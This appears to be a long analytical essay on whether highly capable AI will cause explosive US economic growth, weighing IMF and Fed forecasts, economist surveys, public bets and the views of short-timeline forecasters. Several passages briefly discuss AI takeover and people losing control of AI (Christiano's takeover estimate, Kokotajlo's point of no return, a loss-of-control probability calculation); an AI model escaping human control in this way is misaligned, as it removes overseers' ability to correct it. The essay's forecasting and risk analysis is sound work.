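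Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described a projection in which American output approaches $44 trillion by 2030 at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). Karger and colleagues used economists' median forecasts to project that American GDP will reach $43.7 trillion in 2050. The two projections reach roughly the same output about twenty years apart, though they may use different years' prices. The IMF had already published its October outlook when Clark spoke, so its next full outlook will be the first chance to see whether its staff model anything similar.

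The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has already drawn such a path. Moneywise describes its chart, which has four projections of American output per person to 2050. One continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent growth a year, and another adds a modest AI boost that raises growth to 2.1 percent. The other two show an upside "singularity", in which AI brings runaway growth, and a downside one, in which it brings disaster. The chart is good evidence that economists inside a central bank know about explosive growth, but readers can't tell from it whether those economists would put the chance of that outcome at one in ten or one in ten thousand.

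### Private probabilities and forecasts without charts

The most useful information institutional economists could give would be their anonymous estimates of three probabilities: the chance of highly capable AI by 2030, the chance that growth exceeds 15 percent in some year before 2034 if such AI arrives, and the overall chance of such growth. Someone who answers 50, 2 and 1 percent expects the AI but doubts it would raise growth that much. Someone who answers 5, 60 and 3 percent doubts the AI will arrive by 2030. A third economist might answer 40, 50 and 20 percent while helping to prepare a baseline forecast of 2.2 percent growth. If many economists answered as she did, institutions would be publishing forecasts that concealed what their staff believed.

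The wording and layout of such a survey would matter. Karger and colleagues flagged growth forecasts above 30 percent as potentially implausible and asked the experts who gave them to check for mistakes. They also capped growth at 10 percent when pooling the answers, so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the results. Respondents could keep unusual answers, and the whole checking process lowered economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario only from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. Still, checks that treat growth above 30 percent as a possible mistake are poorly suited to finding people who expect it.

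Vague questions wouldn't help tell the two readings apart. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, roughly four in five respondents in every group expected the world at the end of 2030 to be little changed from 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). That suggests widespread doubt about rapid change, but someone could hold that view and still expect explosive growth in 2032.

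Researchers could measure the charts' influence by showing a chart of past growth to a random half of the economists and asking the other half to forecast without one. The middle half of the economists' answers for the rapid scenario in 2025–2029 ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. With that much variation and about 35 people in each group, the researchers would probably detect a difference of one percentage point. If removing the chart raised the median from 3.3 to 4.3 percent, the chart would have influenced the forecasts, but the economists would still be far from forecasting explosive growth. If the median rose to 12 percent, the survey would offer little support for informed disbelief.

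Institutions could run a similar experiment by asking some staff to forecast 2030 before they see the previous round's figures. This would show how much the old baseline influences the new one, though every economist already knows that American growth is usually about 2 percent.

### Indicators of what the economy will do

In May 2026, AI Frontiers proposed that policymakers watch wage gaps between occupations, the depth of AI adoption in regulated industries, and research output per researcher. All three favoured the sceptics at the time. The table adds newer data and lists observations that could help distinguish between two forecasts: explosive growth by the early 2030s, and very capable AI with modest growth.

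| Observation | If growth is going to explode | If growth will stay modest | Latest reading | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI completes | Keeps rising fast | May also keep rising fast | Doubling every 3.6 months | Only if it stalls |
| Output per hour worked | Normal at first, then far above past rates | Stays within past rates | Up 2.1 percent in a year | Not yet |
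| Wage gaps between occupations | Large changes | Small changes | No narrowing by May 2026 | Weakly |
| Adoption in regulated industries | Spreads quickly and changes how firms work | Stays shallow for years | Below 10 percent in most sectors in May 2026 | Yes |
| Research output per researcher | Rises across the sciences | Rises mainly where checking is cheap | Transformed in mathematics, no change in patents by May 2026 | Yes, outside mathematics |
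| Finished software compared with code written | Releases catch up | Releases lag behind | Code up by as much as 180 percent, releases by 30 | Yes, for one industry |

METR's figure is the most dramatic, but it doesn't help with this disagreement, because sceptics such as Moll and Imas also expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly. A long stall in AI progress, however, would undermine the case for both highly capable AI and explosive growth.

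Wage gaps are harder to interpret than AI Frontiers suggests. It argues that if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople keep their value, AI is automating only easy tasks and Acemoglu is right. But the same pattern appears in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. Compared with a world without AI, wages in that scenario end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in all others, so cognitive workers' pay falls by about a third relative to everyone else's. The scenario differs from a modest one in the size of this shift and in the sharp rise in other workers' pay.

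Wages may also react late. If employers are slow to cut pay, lower demand for workers reduces hiring first. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers, even as wages in those occupations rose. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so it is unclear from the early data whether AI is responsible.

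Adoption is a better indicator because slow adoption was the economists' main reason for expecting modest growth. Firms in health care face licensing, liability and insurance rules that software companies don't, so rapid adoption there would remove much of the sceptics' case. The OECD's December outlook suggests that adoption is slow. Fewer than 10 percent of people use AI at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised around it, according to Xinhua.

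The economists estimated that generative AI would assist with about 10 percent of American working hours in 2030, up from a little over 3 percent in 2024, or with 24 percent if AI progressed rapidly. If the share passed 24 percent by 2028, businesses would be adopting AI faster than the typical economist expected even with highly capable AI. Growth forecasts that depend on slow adoption would then need revising, regardless of how GDP had changed by that time.

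### Research, software and where the work piles up

AI Frontiers sets the threshold for research at the point where output starts to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. In May 2026, patents per researcher showed no obvious change, and drug approvals took as long as before. Mathematics has since approached or crossed that threshold. Other fields may not follow as quickly, because mathematical results don't need laboratories, patients or factories, and computers can check many proofs.

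In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who works 40 hours a week and puts all of that time back into research could do about 20 percent more. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking, which is what sceptics of explosive growth would predict. If the backlogs began to shrink because AI-run laboratories could test ideas as fast as other systems produced them, that would favour the case for explosive growth.

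Software shows the same problem in an industry that has few regulations and adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Bottlenecks as strong as Jones and Tonetti assume could produce a gap this large. If writing code made up half the cost of a release and the elasticity of substitution were 0.3, then 180 percent more code would yield about 30 percent more releases. The cost share is a guess and 180 percent is the top of the range, so the match is partly luck. Companies may also be using the extra code to improve existing products, which a count of releases would miss.

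Someone who expects explosive growth could reply that these studies describe AI that helps people, and that the later stages will speed up once AI can do the testing, checking and selling too. If so, growth in releases should move closer to growth in code over the next two or three years, and downloads or revenue should follow. If AI's abilities keep doubling every few months but the gap stays the same, the bottleneck will look much less like a temporary limit of early systems.

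### Why ordinary growth through 2027 would settle little

American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). This is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Economists forecast almost exactly this rate for 2025–2029 without any assumption about AI, and 3.2 percent if AI progress was rapid. The figure could be read as support for the institutions' forecasts.

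In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, even an economy heading for 15 percent growth in 2030 has ordinary growth now. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that growth will reach at least 15 percent by the end of 2033, spread evenly over the years 2028 to 2033. Ordinary growth in 2027 would leave her probability at 20 percent. If growth then stayed ordinary, her probability should fall to about 17 percent by the end of 2028, 11 percent by the end of 2030, and 4 percent by the end of 2032.

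The institutions' own estimates are even harder to check. Suppose productivity growth normally varies around its trend by about one percentage point from year to year. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, so an extra half point a year would take sixteen years to reach two standard errors. After a decade, productivity data alone might not show whether Georgieva's estimate was right or off by its full amount. A jump to 15 percent growth, however, would be obvious within a few quarters.

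In September 2026 Elon Musk guessed that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4 (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026). The IMF, the OECD and the Federal Reserve all forecast 2.3 or 2.4 percent for that year. If growth comes in near 2.4 percent, Musk will have been wrong about the timing, but the result won't be evidence against a growth explosion in the 2030s. If it reaches 4 percent, the institutions will have missed a boom, but America grew that fast every year from 1997 to 2000 and no explosion followed.

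### The bet on 15 percent growth

A threshold of 15 percent growth in American output per person within a single year would settle more. In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether growth would reach that threshold by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Side | Stakes | Wins if |
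|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | MacAskill $10,000, Albanie $25,000, Cohen $25,000 | Real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak |
| No fast growth | Moll $40,000, Ho $200,000 | No quarter meets that condition |

The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession isn't enough on its own to decide the bet. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. The parties adjust the stakes for inflation and settle as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. There is no escrow, so they have to trust each other to pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

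At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and the other side gains if it is below. Twenty percent is therefore the break-even probability, not either side's estimate. MacAskill and his partners may need a probability well above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, because they would be paid in a world that had just become much richer, where the money would be worth less to them. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important and sides with Moll.

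The threshold is half the usual benchmark for explosive growth but still very demanding. If total output grew by 15 percent while the population grew by 0.5 percent, output per person would rise by 14.4 percent and the fast-growth side would lose. Growth at the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario might therefore fall just short of the threshold. A win for Moll would be strong evidence against explosive growth by 2033, but it would be compatible with growth of 8 or 10 percent, in which case the institutions' forecasts would have been far too low.

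An older bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, allows more time and sets a higher threshold. Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. The energy condition is useful because GDP may measure a transformed economy badly. The blog's author was ready to make a similar bet against Barnett, even though he expected to lose an earlier one to him about AI's abilities. Like Moll, he distinguishes what AI can do from how it will affect growth.

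Neither bet can show why institutions forecast 2 percent, since no institution is a party to either. But it would be useful to ask their staff which side they would take on the same terms. An IMF economist who would happily take Moll's side at four to one, and even at fifty to one, has considered explosive growth and rejected it. If she would rather have MacAskill's side at four to one, the baseline she works on doesn't reflect her own view.

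## How much weight a short-timeline forecaster should give the forecasts

A short-timeline forecaster gives a high probability to transformative or highly capable AI within about five years. How far official forecasts should move her depends on what she has predicted. An economist who expects 2 percent growth and a researcher who expects AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2028 may not disagree. The best-known short-timeline predictions are mostly about what AI will be able to do or whether people will stay in control of it, and few mention GDP.

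### What short-timeline forecasters predict

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he thinks it could transform scientific research first, particularly physics. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, uses "minimal AGI" for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He provisionally puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

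Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his main short-term worry, which is that AI companies are automating AI development.

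The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

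Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) find in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that many experts expect a decisive event, in which either the first country or company with superintelligence gains overwhelming power over its rivals or people lose control of the technology. Others expect AI to take over much of people's work in an economy that still resembles today's. Growth forecasts are most relevant to this second view, because a decisive event could make them wrong without an economic boom first.

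Some people with short timelines do predict fast economic growth. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* gives about 60 percent odds to very rapid AI-driven progress, with growth well above 10 percent and perhaps above 100 percent. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil define their timelines by when American growth passes 5 percent. Barnett expected this between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil between 2055 and 2060.

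The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a harder case. The group calls it a recommendation that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, economic growth in the scenario reaches 50 percent in 2032 and averages 100 percent through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, takes superintelligence seriously but finds these numbers absurd, partly because the public would revolt long before the economy reached them. His objection, like most economists', is to the projected growth.

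Forecasts of capability and of economic change can be decades apart even when the same people make them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, far too little to explain the 69-year gap.

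### Whether growth would move before the decisive events

Some AI forecasters have nevertheless used growth to define their terms. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that such definitions direct attention away from what he thinks matters most, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

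He argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI. Each would require certain abilities and would follow them after some delay. Unless the abilities and delays happen to match, one will come before the other, perhaps by years. He compares predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature.

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For that speedup, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. An AI that advised a political faction could be worth using even at a million dollars a day. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves and off the market. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, businesses are still deploying older inventions when AI research takes off, and world growth jumps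 from 3 percent to 300 percent with no period of 30 percent growth in between.

Kokotajlo also points to the precedent of European empires, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, fast by the standards of earlier history, and by 0.39 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. He conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought, but still believed that the outcome was settled before the acceleration became obvious.

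According to Kokotajlo, Christiano objected because he expected companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so AI would have time to raise growth in the months or years before much better versions existed. But a four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year, and the world economy is growing at about 3 percent. Given Christiano's present estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, there is a substantial chance that superintelligence will arrive before such a doubling.

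Regulation could widen the gap. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine until it is powerful enough to overturn politics. In a reply to Kokotajlo, Matthew Barnett added that new technologies can slow growth at first because firms have to pay for restructuring.

GDP may also fail to register AI that businesses are already using. Clark (2026) describes a paper that puts the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP. The paper estimates that this output, adjusted for quality, is growing by about 2,600 percent a year, but finds the growth "largely invisible in conventional GDP statistics". In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell says that real GDP isn't a quantity of anything. Statisticians combine the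 growth of many goods using their prices, so the result can be a poor guide to how much life has changed when many of the goods are new.

Kokotajlo's main point, that growth is only loosely connected to the events he fears, is convincing. But it gives no reason to expect those events soon, and he says himself that growth might well accelerate first. A forecaster who relies on his argument to say that ordinary growth is no evidence against short timelines should name some other observation that would be, such as a long stall in AI's ability to do research.

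### Whether to defer to people who disagree

A short-timeline forecaster who also expects explosive growth disagrees with most economists. Philosophers have studied how people should respond to discovering such a disagreement.

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007) imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill evenly. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a similar rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before hearing the other person's answer, you should ask how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree, and give your own answer that much weight. If a forecaster gives explosive growth a 40 percent chance once highly capable AI exists, and an economist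 she considers her equal gives it 5 percent, the simple average of their forecasts is 22.5 percent.

Elga's rule may not apply to people who disagree about a complicated question, because they often disagree about many related ones and so may never have regarded each other as equally reliable. A forecaster who thinks economists have misjudged AI for years has a reason to discount their opinions about when transformative AI will arrive. She needs a separate reason to discount their opinions about growth, particularly if all her training is in computer science.

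Thomas Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that the quality of the reasons should settle a disagreement. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other forgot the dessert, the evidence still supports the first friend's answer. On Kelly's view, a forecaster who has found a real flaw in the case for bottlenecks does not have to move halfway towards the economists. This view is hard to apply because people who have reasoned badly usually think they have found a flaw too.

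Neither approach gives much weight to an official baseline. The equal-weight rule applies to people's opinions, and a median of 2.3 percent may not show what the forecasters think about unlikely outcomes. Kelly's approach needs an argument, and a baseline contains no argument about explosive growth. Under both approaches, what economists say when they assume very capable AI is much better evidence.

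A forecaster who expects transformative AI soon should worry more about disagreement among people who follow AI closely than about conservative institutional forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent, while Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20 percent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, doubts that AI could improve itself enormously with a fixed supply of computing power. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A forecaster at 50 percent who considers Erdil her equal has a reason to move towards 35 percent, which is a bigger change than an IMF baseline could justify.

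Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish look to financial markets instead, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so either belief should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). For example, if investors saw a 20 percent chance that growth next year would be 30 percent instead of 2, the one-year real rate would be about 4.6 percentage points higher than if they were certain of 2 percent. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to people when their income doubles. Interest rates, unlike a median forecast, would therefore respond to a small chance of explosive growth. Rates were low when the three first made the argument in 2023, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The main objection is that most investors may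 not have considered the possibility, and the few who have may be unable to move rates. They control little of the money in the bond market, and a bet on higher rates might pay off only when extra money was worth much less to them.

Other market evidence is more favourable to short timelines. Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as informed bets by people with their own money at stake. But investors could make a good return on data centres even if AI raised growth to only 4 percent, so their spending is better evidence for very useful AI than for explosive economic growth.

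### Who the relevant expert is

A prediction such as "AI will bring explosive growth by 2035" is about both AI and economics, and few people know both fields well. One solution is to ask AI specialists when such AI will arrive and economists how it would affect the economy.

AI specialists disagree, however. AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 16 percent chance on average, although the survey's scenario also required very good robots. Those closest to the technology have made more accurate forecasts lately. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time to take six to eighteen months.

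Economists' forecasts of AI's effects are useful only if the economists picture the AI correctly. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, told Faster, Please! that we should discount pronouncements about AI from people who don't use it, and he suspected that Acemoglu doesn't. Yet Mallaby agreed with economists that companies will take a long time to reorganise around AI. An economist who uses a chatbot every day learns a lot about its abilities but very little about how quickly a hospital could change its procedures.

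In the draft *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham says he worked on the economics of AI for two years without ever really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can, including physical work through robots. He expects his friends in economics to find his conclusions obviously wrong and his friends in AI to find them obviously right.

He starts with 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to one person, and doubles their number every year. Once they far outnumber people, the labour force doubles every year too. In a standard model where labour earns two thirds of income, a doubling of labour raises output by

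2^(2/3) − 1 ≈ 59 percent

even if the amount of capital stays the same. (The draft gives a third, which is too low.) Cunningham then supposes that the economy takes twenty years to close half of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. If potential output doubles every year, actual output still almost triples in five years.

The calculation assumes that no work requires people and that land, energy and minerals never run short, though Cunningham agrees that such shortages must eventually limit growth. It is useful because it shows which assumptions economists must reject if they expect modest growth. He thinks that colleagues who predict modest effects because of bottlenecks are predicting that AI that can do all human work is decades away, and he would like to know why they are so confident. He also doubts that the survey forecasts are modest because economists think AGI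 could either raise or lower GDP. If they thought that, their 10th percentile forecasts should be lower when they assume rapid AI progress, but they are higher.

Some of the economists' skepticism about growth may really be skepticism about AI, on which they have no special authority. But Moll and Imas expect AI to keep improving very quickly and still think double-digit growth is extremely unlikely. Economists who have thought hard about very capable AI disagree this much, so their majority opinion on growth deserves real weight, but not enough to settle the question.

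### A case for more weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give the economists' forecasts more weight. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world much as electricity did, over decades. They say that AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace, and that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change. Adoption is slower still in dangerous or important work, because a system that usually succeeds isn't reliable enough.

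Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's power depends on what people let it do in the world, and that high test scores don't provide that power. If they are right, the obstacles that keep growth at 2 percent would also delay a takeover, which would undermine Kokotajlo's claim that a takeover and faster growth could be years apart. Official forecasts would then be useful evidence even for someone who never mentions GDP.

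Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and building sites, and weaker for AI research, which a few companies can automate in their own data centres without waiting for adoption elsewhere. Christiano worries about this process. A forecaster who shares his worry can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still expect highly capable AI by 2030.

### An update in two parts

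These considerations suggest updating estimates of when highly capable AI will arrive separately from estimates of its economic effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to highly capable AI by 2030, and a 40 percent chance that growth becomes explosive within ten years if such AI arrives. She therefore gives a 20 percent chance to both.

The official baselines and estimates are very weak evidence about the AI itself. Economists sometimes exclude transformative AI from their analysis outright. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the argument that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, then sets such AI aside and considers only narrow or specialised systems. Its estimate would have been nearly the same whether or not AGI was close. A likelihood ratio of 0.95 seems fair for evidence like this.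 It lowers the forecaster's odds from 1 to 0.95 and her probability from 50 percent to about 49.

What economists say when they assume highly capable AI is evidence about growth. If such AI really would make growth explode, there might be an even chance that most economists would still expect modest growth, while if it wouldn't, they almost certainly would. That gives a ratio of about 0.5. Her odds fall from 0.67 to 0.33, and her probability from 40 percent to 25. The chance of both is now

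0.49 × 0.25 ≈ 0.12

so it has fallen from 20 percent to 12, nearly all of it because of the second ratio. The chance that highly capable AI arrives by 2030 and growth does not explode has risen from 30 percent to 37. The table shows the chance of both for other ratios.

| Ratio for the AI | Chance of the AI by 2030 | Both, if the ratio for growth is 0.9 | Both, if 0.5 | Both, if 0.25 | Both, if 0.1 |
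|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49% | 18% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

Someone who defers heavily to economists about growth might choose 0.1 for the second ratio. She would then give only a 3 percent chance to explosive growth following AI that arrives by 2030, but still a 49 percent chance to the AI arriving by then. To lower that 49 percent to 33, she would have to believe that the institutions would be half as likely to publish their present forecasts if the AI were coming as if it were not, which is hard to reconcile with how they make those forecasts.

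The two ratios must come from different evidence. If the baselines were half as likely in a world heading for explosive growth, they would also be evidence against the AI. Their likelihood ratio for the AI would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.8, which would put the probability of the AI at 44 percent and the probability of both the AI and explosive growth at 11 percent.

A forecaster who worries mainly about losing control of AI can do a similar calculation. Suppose she gives loss of control a 20 percent chance if highly capable AI arrives, which makes the overall risk 10 percent. If she agrees with Kokotajlo that loss of control doesn't depend on growth, the risk falls only to 9.7 percent. If she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the same obstacles would hold back both growth and loss of control, she should also apply the ratio of 0.5 to this risk, which falls to about 5 percent.

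### Counting the economists' arguments once

The ratio of 0.5 assumes that the economists' view is new to her, but many short-timeline forecasters have known the arguments for years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, considered several growth models and opposing readings of history, and the economist Benjamin Jones reviewed it. A forecaster who read the report and the review and settled on 40 percent may already have taken most of the economists' case into account.

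Suppose she had started at 52 percent, and the arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption brought her down to 40. That is a ratio of 0.625 for the arguments alone. If the arguments and the economists' opinions together have a ratio of 0.5, the opinions add only

0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8

to someone who knows the arguments. Learning that most economists accept them should therefore lower her from 40 percent to about 35, and the chance of both the AI and explosive growth to 17 percent. If she applied the full 0.5, she would end up at 25 and 12 percent, having counted the arguments twice.

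The remaining ratio is below 1 because she may have misjudged the arguments. Economists who have spent their careers studying growth may see that an objection is stronger than she thinks, or know of evidence they haven't written down. How far their agreement should move her depends partly on how carefully she has checked the arguments. It should move her only a little if she has worked through the bottleneck formula, tried other elasticities and can say which assumption she rejects, but much more if she dismissed the argument after reading a summary.

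She may also have allowed for their opinions already. If she expected the typical economist to forecast 3 or 4 percent growth even with very rapid AI progress, and set her own probability with that in mind, the survey should hardly move her. The same applies to an economist who has already worked through models of full automation and rejected their assumptions. Hearing that Cunningham finds those models persuasive should move that economist less than it would move a colleague who had never considered them.
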